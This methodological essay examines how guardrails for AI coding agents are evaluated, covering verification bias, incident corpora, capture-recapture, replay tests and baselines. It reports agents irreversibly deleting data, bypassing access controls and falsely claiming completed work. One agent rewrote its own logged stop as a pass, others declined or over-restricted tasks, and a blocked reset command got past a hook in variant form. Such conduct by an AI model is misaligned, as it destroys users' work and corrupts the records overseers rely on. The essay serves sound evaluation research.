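Medical researchers call a very similar problem verification bias. To find out how well a screening test works, they need a more reliable test to show who is ill. That test may be invasive or expensive, so doctors give it mainly to patients with a positive screening result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as an example. Men usually have a biopsy only if their PSA is above a threshold, and in one group of 6,691 men, only 705 had a biopsy.

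If researchers analyse only the men who had biopsies, they leave out most of the cancers that the blood test missed, so sensitivity, the medical term for recall, comes out too high. They also leave out most of the healthy men with negative results, so specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, comes out too low. The error was once very common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

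A guardrail in daily use creates the same conditions. Users usually see a blocked action and can judge whether the block was right, but they rarely look at an allowed action unless something goes wrong later. Suppose a guardrail blocks 100 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers judge 60 of those to be harmful. They also check a random 99 of the 9,900 allowed actions and find one harmful. Among the actions they reviewed, the guardrail caught 60 of 61 harmful ones, or 98%. But they reviewed only one in every 100 allowed actions, so the one miss suggests about 100 misses in total. A better estimate of the catch rate is therefore 60 of 160, or 38%. The same correction lowers the false positive rate from 29% of the harmless actions they reviewed to about 0.4% of all harmless actions.

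Begg and Greenes proposed this kind of correction for medical tests. It assumes that, among cases with the same test result, harmful ones are no more likely to be checked than the rest. This holds when the checked cases are drawn at random, but not when they come from a log of complaints. The corrected estimate is unstable when reviewers find few misses. If they found two harmful actions among the 99 instead of one, the estimated catch rate would fall to 23%, and if they found none, it would rise to 100%. The simulation study that uses the PSA example also found that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

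Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for negative results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the confirming test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. A builder who counts an allowed action as harmless because nobody complained is using the same kind of check, which is most likely to miss failures that go unnoticed.

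### The May 2026 corpus of coding-agent failures

Al Hasan and Biswas studied how coding agents fail in ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. They collected 16,586 issues, the reports and requests that users post publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub, from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which narrowed the set to 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547, rejecting setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and ordinary bugs that had done no operational damage.

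An incident could have more than one label. In 40.4% of the incidents the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 24.5% it irreversibly destroyed files or data without permission. It bypassed an access control in 18.3% and claimed to have done something it had not done in 15.7%. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical severity. Over 65% occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration.

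This does not show that agents are most likely to fail at those two jobs. As Al Hasan and Biswas say in their discussion of limitations, the corpus contains only confirmed failures, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability of failure per task. For bug fixing, that estimate would require the total number of fixes that agents attempted, which nobody counted. If developers mostly use agents to fix bugs, bug fixing could top the list even if agents failed at it less often than at any other job. Yet Al Hasan and Biswas conclude in their results section that letting an agent change a codebase makes a breakdown significantly more likely, which the corpus cannot show. Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The monthly number of failure labels roughly doubled from June to July 2025, but the number of people using the agents may have grown as well.

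*Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, counted both how often each kind of rule applied and how often agents failed to follow it. Agents failed 23.8% of the time on rules that required them to do something and 20.8% of the time on rules that forbade or limited something. The first kind accounted for 77.1% of the 8,440 failures and the second for 20.8%, largely because the test applied the first kind 27,306 times and the second only 8,443 times. Those shares alone would make agents seem far worse at doing what they are told than at holding back.

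Severity also depends on where the incidents come from. Nearly 60% of the GitHub incidents were high or critical, while Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the 16,118 failures in their session logs led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer. Just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The two studies used different scales, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but selection probably explains much of the contrast. A developer who loses 3,000 lines of working code has a reason to file a public report, whereas one whose agent ignores a formatting request will usually just repeat the request, which only a session log records. A guardrail against destructive commands would therefore look much more useful in a test built from the GitHub reports than in one built from the session logs.

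### Recovering the missing failures

Logging every session, including the uneventful ones, provides the denominator for a failure rate. *FedReady* states that its incident shares are not failure rates because its builders had no reliable count of runs. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) had such a count for a coding agent at Meta. The researchers first read hundreds of sessions that users had marked "Dislike" to identify kinds of misbehaviour, then ran classifiers for those kinds on 42,920 randomly sampled sessions and found misbehaviour in about 29%. They could not have calculated that rate from the disliked sessions alone. But because the categories came from complaints, both stages would miss any kind of failure that users never notice.

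Reviewing a random sample of uneventful sessions can reveal such failures. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) similarly reviewed 20 randomly chosen patient records a month for four years, whether or not anyone had reported a problem, and compared the results with voluntary reports. Random sampling also makes the weighting straightforward, because the reviewers know each record's chance of selection. In the invented log above, dividing the visible counts by 0.9 and the quiet ones by 0.05 would restore the true catch rate of 35%, but nobody knows those two numbers for a real incident log.

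Reviewing sessions that appear uneventful takes time, and most of them contain no incident. Hospital reviewers save time by looking for triggers, such as a blood transfusion or an abnormal laboratory result, that mark a record for closer reading. For a coding agent, a trigger could be a deletion or a change of permissions. Reviewers can read a larger share of the sessions with triggers, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

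Capture-recapture estimates how many failures everyone missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it since the 1990s to estimate the bugs left after an inspection. Suppose two reviewers search the same sessions independently. One finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If that reviewer also found 30% of all failures, the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. In general:

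estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in common

Together the reviewers found 58 different failures, so about 42 have not been found. Early users of the method could not check such estimates. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), the first study in software inspection covered 13 review sessions whose true number of defects was unknown.

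Estimating the total number of failures from the overlap between two reviewers' lists gives too low a figure when both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious failures. Suppose there are 200 failures, 20 obvious and 180 subtle. The first reviewer finds 16 obvious and 24 subtle ones, and the second finds 12 obvious and 18 subtle ones. Even if they never confer, they would be expected to share about 9.6 obvious failures (16 × 12 / 20) and 2.4 subtle ones (24 × 18 / 180). Their lists of 40 and 30 would then have 12 failures in common, giving an estimate of 100 (40 × 30 / 12), half the true number. The obvious failures inflate the overlap, so the reviewers seem to have found most of the failures. Separate estimates for the two groups would give the right totals, but the one for subtle failures would depend on an overlap of only two or three cases.

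Using language models as reviewers does not remove the problem. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three models each audit a set of documents three times. The documents contained 47 known out-of-date statements, and all nine audits missed the same 12. If the audits had been independent and every statement equally hard to find, the expected number missed by all nine would have been less than one.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture on agents' logs for which the true count was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of 316 to 353 actions in total and interrupted two activity logs at the same moment, so both lost many of the same actions. Estimates from these two logs were on average 54 actions too low, and the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then added a record of the system's final state, which also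 misses actions but for a different reason: later actions can overwrite or undo their effects. With this record, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs excluded for technical faults count as failures.

The method can still fail without any sign in the estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs miss an additional fifth of the actions that were not visible in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, yet the intervals barely widened. To count failures rather than actions, it makes sense to combine sources that miss different failures, such as users' complaints and an automatic comparison of files before and after each session. Two people reading the same chat transcripts are less useful together, because both will miss a failure that shows up only in a cloud bill.

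### What selected incidents are good for

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, even if the incident reached the log by an unusual route. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. The three most common kinds of failure in their GitHub reports had a combined count of only two in those papers. Someone designing a guardrail from the papers alone could easily have left those failures out.

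Incidents can also show where a fix should go. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 public incidents with coding agents. It states that they cannot show how common any failure is. For each incident, it compares the limits the user set with those the software enforced and identifies the stage at which they diverged. For the best-documented cases, it checks this diagnosis against the code and the fix that developers adopted. In one of the *FedReady* incidents, artificial test data had lost some required fields. Seven attempts to repair the training code failed, but keeping the fields intact solved the problem.

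Once builders understand an incident, they can turn it into a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. Such a test doesn't need to represent typical failures. But it covers only the recorded form of the failure, so builders get more from each incident if they also test unreported variants, such as `rm -r -f` after an incident with `rm -rf`.

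## Stories of prevented incidents without a comparison

Builders also use incidents as evidence without turning them into test cases. An agent does something harmful, the builder adds a rule, and when the failure does not come back, the builder concludes that the rule prevented it. But nobody observed whether the failure would have come back over the same weeks without the rule.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) gives a typical example from Microsoft. When a human reviewer caught a coding agent in a mistake that could plausibly recur, the team added a rule against it to the agent's standing instructions. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of error after the team had added rules against them, and reported a "measured 0% recurrence rate". They call the result observational and note that they had no control group.

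### What else could keep a failure away

Chance is the simplest alternative explanation for quiet weeks under a safety rule. If the rule has no effect and a failure has a 10% chance of occurring each week, independently of other weeks, the probability of five weeks without a failure is 0.9^5, or 59%. The same formula applies to clean test runs.

| Weekly chance of the failure | Chance of five quiet weeks under a useless rule | Quiet weeks needed to bring that chance below 5% |
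|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

Five weeks without a failure are therefore good evidence that a rule works if the failure used to happen every other week, but almost no evidence if it was rare. The most serious failures, such as a deleted database, are usually rare. Builders also tend to have many rules. Someone who adds 20 useless rules, each against a failure with a 10% chance of happening in any week, can expect about 12 of them to go five weeks without a failure and look like successes.

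Aggarwal and Ghalaty count 74 "session-exposures" without a recurrence by adding up the sessions that followed each rule. There were only 11 sessions in all, and each error could have recurred in six to ten of them. Six sessions without a recurrence are compatible with a recurrence rate of up to 39% per session.

Regression to the mean is a more systematic problem, because it depends on when builders add rules. Suppose an agent causes one failure a week on average, at random, and after any week with three or more, its builder adds a rule that has no effect. Those weeks average 3.3 failures, and the weeks after them average one, like any other week, so the average falls by 70%. The drop appears because the builder is comparing against an unusually bad week. Comparing the later weeks with a long record from before the rule removes most of this effect.

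Something other than the tool may also have changed at about the same time. A newer model may no longer make the mistake. The user may have started making backups or giving clearer instructions after the incident. The work may have shifted to tasks where the failure cannot happen. In Aggarwal and Ghalaty's deployment, only four of the 11 sessions were for generating code, while three were for reviewing it and two for investigating incidents. Most of the nine errors were mistakes in writing code, such as building log messages incorrectly, which an agent cannot make when it is only reading code.

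Sometimes the builder has made two changes. In one of the nine errors, the agent closed a network connection object that the software framework manages itself. The team wrote a rule against this and also narrowed an older rule that had told the agent to close every object of that general type. Either change could have stopped the error, and the new rule may have been needed only because of the older one. Yin (2021), in *Analyzing Case Study Evidence*, calls this a commingled rival, meaning that the intervention and something else both contributed to the result.

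A longer period without incidents makes chance a less plausible explanation, but it also gives models, tasks and users more time to change, so it is not enough by itself to show that a guardrail worked. Yin advises researchers to look for evidence of each rival explanation as vigorously as if they were trying to prove it. For a guardrail, that means recording the date of every model upgrade and counting how many times the failure could have happened.

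### A builder who checked

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, whose ledger of 118 agent failures came up earlier, went further and replayed some of the failures without their fixes. The ledger covers a private repository of notes and short scripts for a job search, language study and personal administration. Three AI agent tools edited the repository daily under one set of rules, and the study follows them from 4 September to 15 October 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi designed and used the system, wrote most of the fixes and ran the study, so this is a builder's own test, though an unusually candid one.

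The ledger offers little support for prevention stories. After their fixes, 39 failures came back and eight did not. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, in 53 cases because the study ended less than seven days after the fix. A failure counted as not coming back if it stayed away for just seven days. A failure with a 10% chance of recurring each week would meet that standard 90% of the time even if the rule meant to prevent it were useless. A builder could still have written a persuasive paper by reporting only those eight cases and omitting the other 110.

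The 39 recurrences don't show that most rules fail, either. In 57 of the 118 cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi corrected the affected file without adding a rule or check. Also, a case is settled as soon as the problem recurs, but it takes at least a week to establish that the problem hasn't recurred, so a short study will tend to find too many recurrences among its settled cases.

Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures. These were statements in one file that became false when another file changed. But 35 of the 48 came from 14 October alone, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran two full audits of the repository. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures, or 16% instead of 41%. If a builder had introduced a documentation rule on 15 October, recorded errors would have immediately dropped steeply simply because the audits were over.

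Whether a check appears to have worked also depends on how broadly its builder defines "the same failure." In late September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Wrong counts of scripts and skills (instruction files for particular tasks) then turned up, and new checks for those followed on 3 October. References to retired scripts came next, with a fix on 9 October. After each new check, a different kind of stale statement appeared within one to nine days. A builder could truthfully report that each check had removed the pattern it was written for, even though the documentation kept going out of date in other ways.

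### How often an audit notices a failure

A failure can also seem to have gone away because nobody noticed its return. In the repository's monthly audit, a language model compares the documentation with the files and their history. The nine runs described earlier, three on each of three Claude models, tested this audit. Besides the 47 real stale statements, the documents contained 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted.

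| Model | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Every model found planted errors more easily than real ones, probably because of the kinds that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose. Most were errors a model can spot by comparing two places, such as a wrong file path or a schedule that disagreed with another file. All nine runs found every wrong schedule, but they found only a third of the planted errors that misdescribed what a script does. A builder who had tested the audit with planted errors alone would have concluded that the Sonnet version catches 80% of stale statements, when it caught half of the real ones.

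The 50% may be too high, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 real errors. The set therefore favours errors that such models notice. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so a reported error is almost certainly real. But a clean audit is weak evidence that an old error has not returned, because a single run on the best model would miss a returning error about half the time.

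### Replaying five failures

For the replay, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one identical except that it included the fix. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 then received the original task three times in each copy, for 30 runs in total. Because the model and task were the same in both copies, neither a model upgrade nor a change of work could explain a difference between them.

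| Failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix | Did the runs test the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts after adding a skill | Check before saving to the repository | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Quoting a decision that a later note had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Check before saving to the repository | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |
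| Destroying unsaved notes with a reset command | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined | No |

The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not occur in either copy. This does not show that all three fixes had become unnecessary, because the runs never tested two of them. In the cover-letter task, no draft contained an em-dash, so the check had nothing to reject. Both copies also included a written ban on em-dashes, so the runs could not show whether that ban was still needed. In the reset task, all six runs first saved the user's notes to a separate file and none tried the destructive command, so the hook that blocks it had nothing to block.

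The time-estimate task failed as a test because the agent declined it all six times. The copies dated from earlier in the autumn, but the agent read the real date, 19 October, from the computer's clock, so the deadlines listed in the repository seemed very close. Another rule in the repository requires agents to put off inessential work when a deadline is near. The study also lost one run of the skill-count task because of this rule, so that result is 0 of 2 rather than 0 of 3.

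That leaves two fixes that were actually tested. The rule about reversed decisions made no difference, since the agent read the newest note first in all six runs, with or without the rule. If Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had just kept the rule and counted weeks without an incident, the rule would have received credit for something Sonnet 5.5 did anyway. The evidence is thin, because three clean runs rule out only very high failure rates, and the reconstructed prompt may have lacked some detail that triggered the original mistake. The original failures also happened on other models, so the replay does not show whether the rule was useful when it was new.

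All three runs without the check on skill counts left one or two counts out of date, while the two runs that went ahead with the check ended with correct counts. If the check had no effect, the three failures could have fallen among the five runs in ten equally likely ways, only one of which puts all three in the copy without the check. The p-value is therefore 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a third clean run with the check would only have lowered it to 0.05.

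But the p-value doesn't account for what happened within the runs. With the check in place, the agent first made the same mistake as in the other copy and tried to save its work with the wrong counts. The check blocked the save and printed the incorrect lines, and the agent corrected them. For this repository and this model, seeing the check's effect step by step is much better evidence than a p-value of 0.10 would suggest.

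Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed two of the failures on other models to see whether newer models still made these mistakes. Two older Claude models wrote an em-dash in 2 of 12 cover letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote none in 12. This fits the idea that model upgrades remove failures, but if all 24 drafts had been equally likely to contain an em-dash, both would have fallen among the older models' drafts 24% of the time. One of the two appeared in a copy with the check, which rejected it, and the agent removed it. Sonnet 4.5 did not decline the time-estimate task, and the agent running on it overestimated badly in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it.

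The ledger also records fixes that caused harm. To stop agents from editing outdated copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a timer that synchronized the repository in the background. The timer ran while agents were working and set their unsaved edits aside 197 times, which sometimes caused conflicts between versions of a file. A report that covered only whether agents still edited outdated copies would have left this out.

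The 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so few builders can say a comparison is too expensive, at least when they still have the old files and can easily separate the fix from other changes.

### Replaying a single action

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains why running an agent again rarely reproduces what it did, which makes some failures hard to recreate. A language model can answer differently even on settings meant to make it consistent, the outside data the agent reads may have changed, and one different step leads to others. The paper's tool records each model answer and tool use during a run, so a developer can later play back part of the recording and run the rest with new code.

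In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, an agent asked to make a trade of about $1,000 instead sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Their replay test feeds the recorded order to a new version of the trading tool that limits the value of orders, and the tool blocks it. On all six incidents, the tests failed the unguarded code and passed the guarded version. Chawla and Koul point out that they wrote the incidents, guards and tests together and simulated the model's answers. The results therefore show that the method works on these cases, but they don't measure how well it detects faults in general.

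Such a replay can show that a guardrail would have stopped the recorded action, but it cannot show how often an agent would have tried that action again. The guardrail prevents an incident only if an agent tries the action again and the guardrail stops it. Replaying a recorded model answer also cannot test a written rule, because the rule is supposed to change the answer. To test the rule, the developer has to run the model again, several times with the rule and several times without it.

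A replay of a single incident also covers only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, and their tests detected 51 of them. No test built from these recordings could have detected another 110, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision with and without the change. *AgentGuard* avoids this dependence on the original incidents, because its builders wrote their rules from 461 recorded failures on 282 tasks and set aside another 100 tasks for testing them.

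### Two reports without a control

Abdo and Brom (2026) designed a workflow for coding agents and, in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied how agents behaved under it. They examined nine pieces of work in seven projects, ranging from a Fortran program to books and the paper itself. In this workflow, a main agent hands each task to a helper agent, with a list of the files the helper may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory to look for changes that no task had declared.

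The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 such checks, and only one of the 11 came from the helper. Six came from a cloud-storage program, three from the main agent acting on requests users had made or were said to have made, and one from a test command that rebuilt some files. Abdo and Brom explicitly decline to present this as evidence that the file lists kept the helper within its task, though a builder could easily do so. Every task had a file list, so they cannot tell how often the helper would have strayed without one.

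They also cite an experiment by Yubin Qu and colleagues that did include this comparison. In 76 pairs of scenarios, a coding agent never went beyond its task when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorized and out of scope. When the researchers removed only that statement, it did so in 17.1% of runs. This makes it more plausible that the file lists helped Abdo and Brom's agents too. But Qu and colleagues used a different model and different tasks, so we can't use their 17.1% to estimate how often Abdo and Brom's agents would have gone beyond their tasks without the lists.

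The main agent kept its own records, which gave Abdo and Brom another reason for caution. The workflow's rules required the check to stop work on any undeclared change, but it did so in only four of the 11 cases. In another case, the agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to rewrite it as a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the original entry survived. Abdo and Brom read all the records and also found undeclared changes in checks the agent had marked as clean. A log kept by the agent under test can therefore make a guardrail look better than it is.

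*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a larger project, in which a single developer with a background mainly in chemistry used Claude Code to build a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in 283 sessions over 70 days. Vasilopoulos kept 34 specification documents that the agent could look up to recall how the program worked. The document on saving players' progress came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and Vasilopoulos reports that those sessions produced no save-related bugs.

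The 74 sessions offered fewer than 74 chances to make the mistake, since by Vasilopoulos's account five new features in that period involved saved data. If those five were the real opportunities, finding no bugs is compatible with a true rate of up to 45% per feature. Vasilopoulos also gave no rate of such bugs from before the document existed. The typical bug here, such as a temporary bonus that becomes permanent, could also easily go unnoticed.

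Another of the four case studies compares two features. The first was an in-game shop, and Vasilopoulos needed several attempts to correct by hand how the program sent updates between players' computers. Vasilopoulos then wrote down the lessons from that work, and the agent got the next such feature right the first time. The document may well have been the reason, but Vasilopoulos had also solved the problem once by then, and the comparison covers only one feature before the document and one after.

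Vasilopoulos states that the study makes no causal claims and could not separate the documents' effect from the developer's growing experience. Yet the account of the shop concludes that the document "prevented" the agent from repeating the earlier trial and error. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, in an otherwise careful paper, omits the disclaimer and summarizes Vasilopoulos as reporting that the system prevented repeated failures in four case studies. One of the four was mainly about discovering that a document was missing, and another was about tracking down a difficult bug.

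### What a single case can establish

Critics of prevention stories should take seriously the long-standing defence of evidence from single cases. In the 1960s Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley wrote that uncontrolled studies of one group at one time were "of almost no scientific value". Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that Campbell had reversed this view by 1975. Flyvbjerg argues that researchers who study a case closely often find that their expectations were wrong, because a theory has to fit so many of the case's details.

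A single case can disprove a universal claim. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook was supposed to block the command `git reset --hard`, but it missed the same command with an extra option before `reset`. This miss disproves the claim that the hook blocks every destructive reset, and a control group would not make the disproof stronger. Similarly, the main agent's attempt to rewrite its own stop disproves any claim that agents always apply such rules to themselves faithfully.

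Cases can also reveal a mechanism. According to *Guidelines for conducting and reporting case study research in software engineering* (Runeson and Höst, 2009), case studies provide a deeper understanding of what they examine, but not the same evidence of cause and effect as a controlled experiment. For example, Abdo and Brom's records show that users' mid-task requests were a common source of undeclared changes. A designer can act on that without knowing how common such requests are elsewhere.

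A well-chosen single case can support a wider conclusion. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether industrial solvents cause brain damage. It studied one workplace that followed every safety regulation, because if workers suffered damage even there, workers in less careful workplaces probably did too. If the clinic had found no damage, it would have learned little about the less careful ones.

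A builder's own project is a favorable place to test a guardrail, because the builder knows the tool, wrote the rules with this project in mind and notices when something goes wrong. A guardrail that fails there will probably fail in other places too, but success there doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. Most stories of prevented incidents are successes from this kind of project.

The defence of case studies also does not extend to claims about what would have happened otherwise, which prevention stories usually base on one case and one explanation. Runeson and Höst accept before-and-after comparisons as a form of case study but warn that the factor that made the difference may be hard to isolate. They also recommend looking for explanations that contradict the researcher's own. *Case study research and causal inference*, which argues that case studies have helped to explain inequalities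 in health, concludes that a single study of any design is unlikely to provide evidence for every link in a complex causal chain.

*Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* argues that how far a case can be generalized depends partly on what people already know about the causes involved. A single case is therefore better evidence for a code check than for a written rule. Anyone can read a script that blocks a command and see why the command did not run, so one log entry is good evidence that the script stopped that action. A written rule leaves no such entry when it works. The agent may mention the rule in its reasoning, but it might have behaved the same way without it, as Sonnet 5.5 did when it read the newest note first. Evidence for a written rule has to come from a comparison, such as a replay or a trial that switches the rule on and off at random.

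## Scores without a baseline

Many builders report a guardrail's score without a baseline, meaning something to compare the guardrail with. One possible baseline is no guardrail, which a trial tests by switching a rule on and off. A catch rate of 90% does not show that a guardrail is useful, because the agent might have abandoned most of those harmful actions anyway, file permissions might have stopped them, or a ten-line script might have caught just as many.

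| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No guardrail | How much harm would have happened anyway? |
| A trivial rule, such as block everything, block nothing or match keywords | Does the guardrail do better than something anyone could write in minutes? |
| A general model prompted to do the same job | Was a purpose-built tool worth building? |
| Current practice | What does the guardrail add to the protection people already have? |
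| A placebo, such as random rules of equal length | Does the content matter, or would any added text do? |

Few evaluations need all five. A team deciding whether to install a guardrail mostly needs to know what it adds to current practice, while a builder who claims to have found the right wording for a rule needs a placebo.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A guardrail with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate catches 8 of the 10 and raises about 500 false alarms. The table compares the guardrail with three trivial rules. The figures for the keyword list are invented.

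| | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Share of all decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 8 | 500 | 99.5% |
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Block everything | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Keyword list | 7 | 100 | 99.9% |

The tool that never blocks anything has the highest accuracy here, meaning the largest share of correct decisions. Accuracy counts a deleted database and an unnecessary block as equally bad errors, so when harm is rare, it mostly measures how seldom a tool blocks. Recall alone has the opposite problem, because a tool that blocks everything gets a perfect score.

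Compared with no guardrail, this one raises about 63 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. If a false alarm wastes one minute, that is about an hour per catch, which is worthwhile if the harm is a lost database. Compared with the keyword list, however, the guardrail catches one more harmful action and raises 400 more false alarms, so the extra catch wastes almost seven hours. The guardrail's own scores are the same in both comparisons. With 8 catches out of 10, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 44% to 97%, so a test this small could not establish that it catches more than the keyword list.

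### A general model as the baseline

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that screen text, images, audio and video. It compared eight purpose-built guardrails with seven general models that were simply asked whether an input was safe. Two general models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the highest overall scores, 91.9 and 87.6 out of 100. The best purpose-built guardrail, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0.

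The overall score combines scores for catching harmful inputs, passing ordinary harmless inputs, and passing harmless inputs designed to set off false alarms (called reliability). The first score alone would have been misleading. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model, scored 80.3 for catching harmful inputs, well above OmniGuard-7B's 67.1. But it passed only about 35% of ordinary harmless inputs, compared with OmniGuard's 97%, so it was not far from a rule that blocks everything.

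The comparison at the top is also uneven because MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters and OmniGuard-7B has about seven billion. A fairer baseline for OmniGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the general model its builders trained further to make it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B catches more, scoring about 74 to OmniGuard's 67, but it is less reliable, scoring 72 to OmniGuard's 98. When Wang and colleagues trained a larger general model as a guardrail themselves, the trained model had the opposite result, catching more than the original but with lower reliability.

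Some of these differences may only reflect how cautious each model is. A builder can make almost any classifier catch more by letting it block more, so recall is best compared at the same false positive rate. A general model's caution also depends on its instructions. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested general models with a simple prompt, a detailed one, and one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Enkrypt AI, which employs the researchers, sells one of the guardrails in the comparison, so this is partly a builder's own test, but the design is worth copying. A purpose-built classifier that only matches a general model may still be worth having for its speed, because the paper reports that checks using a large language model typically take five to ten times as long.

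### How weak baselines spread

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, shows how a whole field can overlook simple baselines. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods presented at leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a person already liked, often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

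The inventors of Collaborative Memory Networks, one of the original seven, reported that it beat every baseline on three data sets, but they did not explain how they tuned those baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method, and on every data set at least one of them then beat the network. On Epinions, a set of product ratings, the best method was to recommend the same popular items to everyone. For 54% of users, its top five items included the one the researchers had hidden, compared with 42% for the network. On the other two data sets this rule did very badly, with 18% against the network's 81% and 17% against its 69%. It makes sense to try several trivial rules, because it is hard to know in advance which will do well.

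Weak baselines spread when researchers compare a new neural method only with earlier neural methods. If the earlier ones never beat a simple method, the new one can improve on them and still be worse than the simple method. The same can happen when a builder shows that a new classifier beats last year's. A comparison can also mislead if a builder spends weeks adjusting a classifier and then compares it with a general model given a single hasty prompt, or with a keyword list copied from an old project. The baseline should get the same development data and comparable tuning.

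### Rules, other rules and no rules

Baselines matter even more for written rules, which have no catch rate because they don't block anything. Their builders usually report how well the agent performed with the rules in place.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files, which describe a project to a coding agent and often include rules. They ran four pairings of agent and model on 438 programming tasks, with no file and with a model-written file. For 138 of the tasks, they also tested a file written by the project's developers. Compared with no file, model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on one task set and 2% on the other, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% or more.

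The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). A study that compared only these two kinds of file could have reported this as a success for developers' files, without good evidence that either kind was better than no file.

The files did affect the agents' behavior. Agents used a package tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. So a builder who shows that agents follow a rule has not shown that the rule helps. But Gloaguen and colleagues measured only whether agents completed their tasks, and a rule against deleting files could prevent a disaster without changing the completion rate.

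Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, also looked for bugs and forbidden actions. Four coding agents worked on small programs with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral placebo file of the same length. The agents produced no real bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for under any of the three conditions. Testing only the rules file would have given the rules a perfect record, but the other two conditions show that there were no such bugs for the rules to prevent.

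The rules also lowered one agent's score. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without a file but 67.7% with the rules. It passed 100% with the neutral file, so the drop came from the content of the rules, not the extra text. One rule required protection against duplicate requests, which the tasks had not called for. Codex CLI added it, and its code then failed hidden tests that Dhuri had written to match the tasks. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

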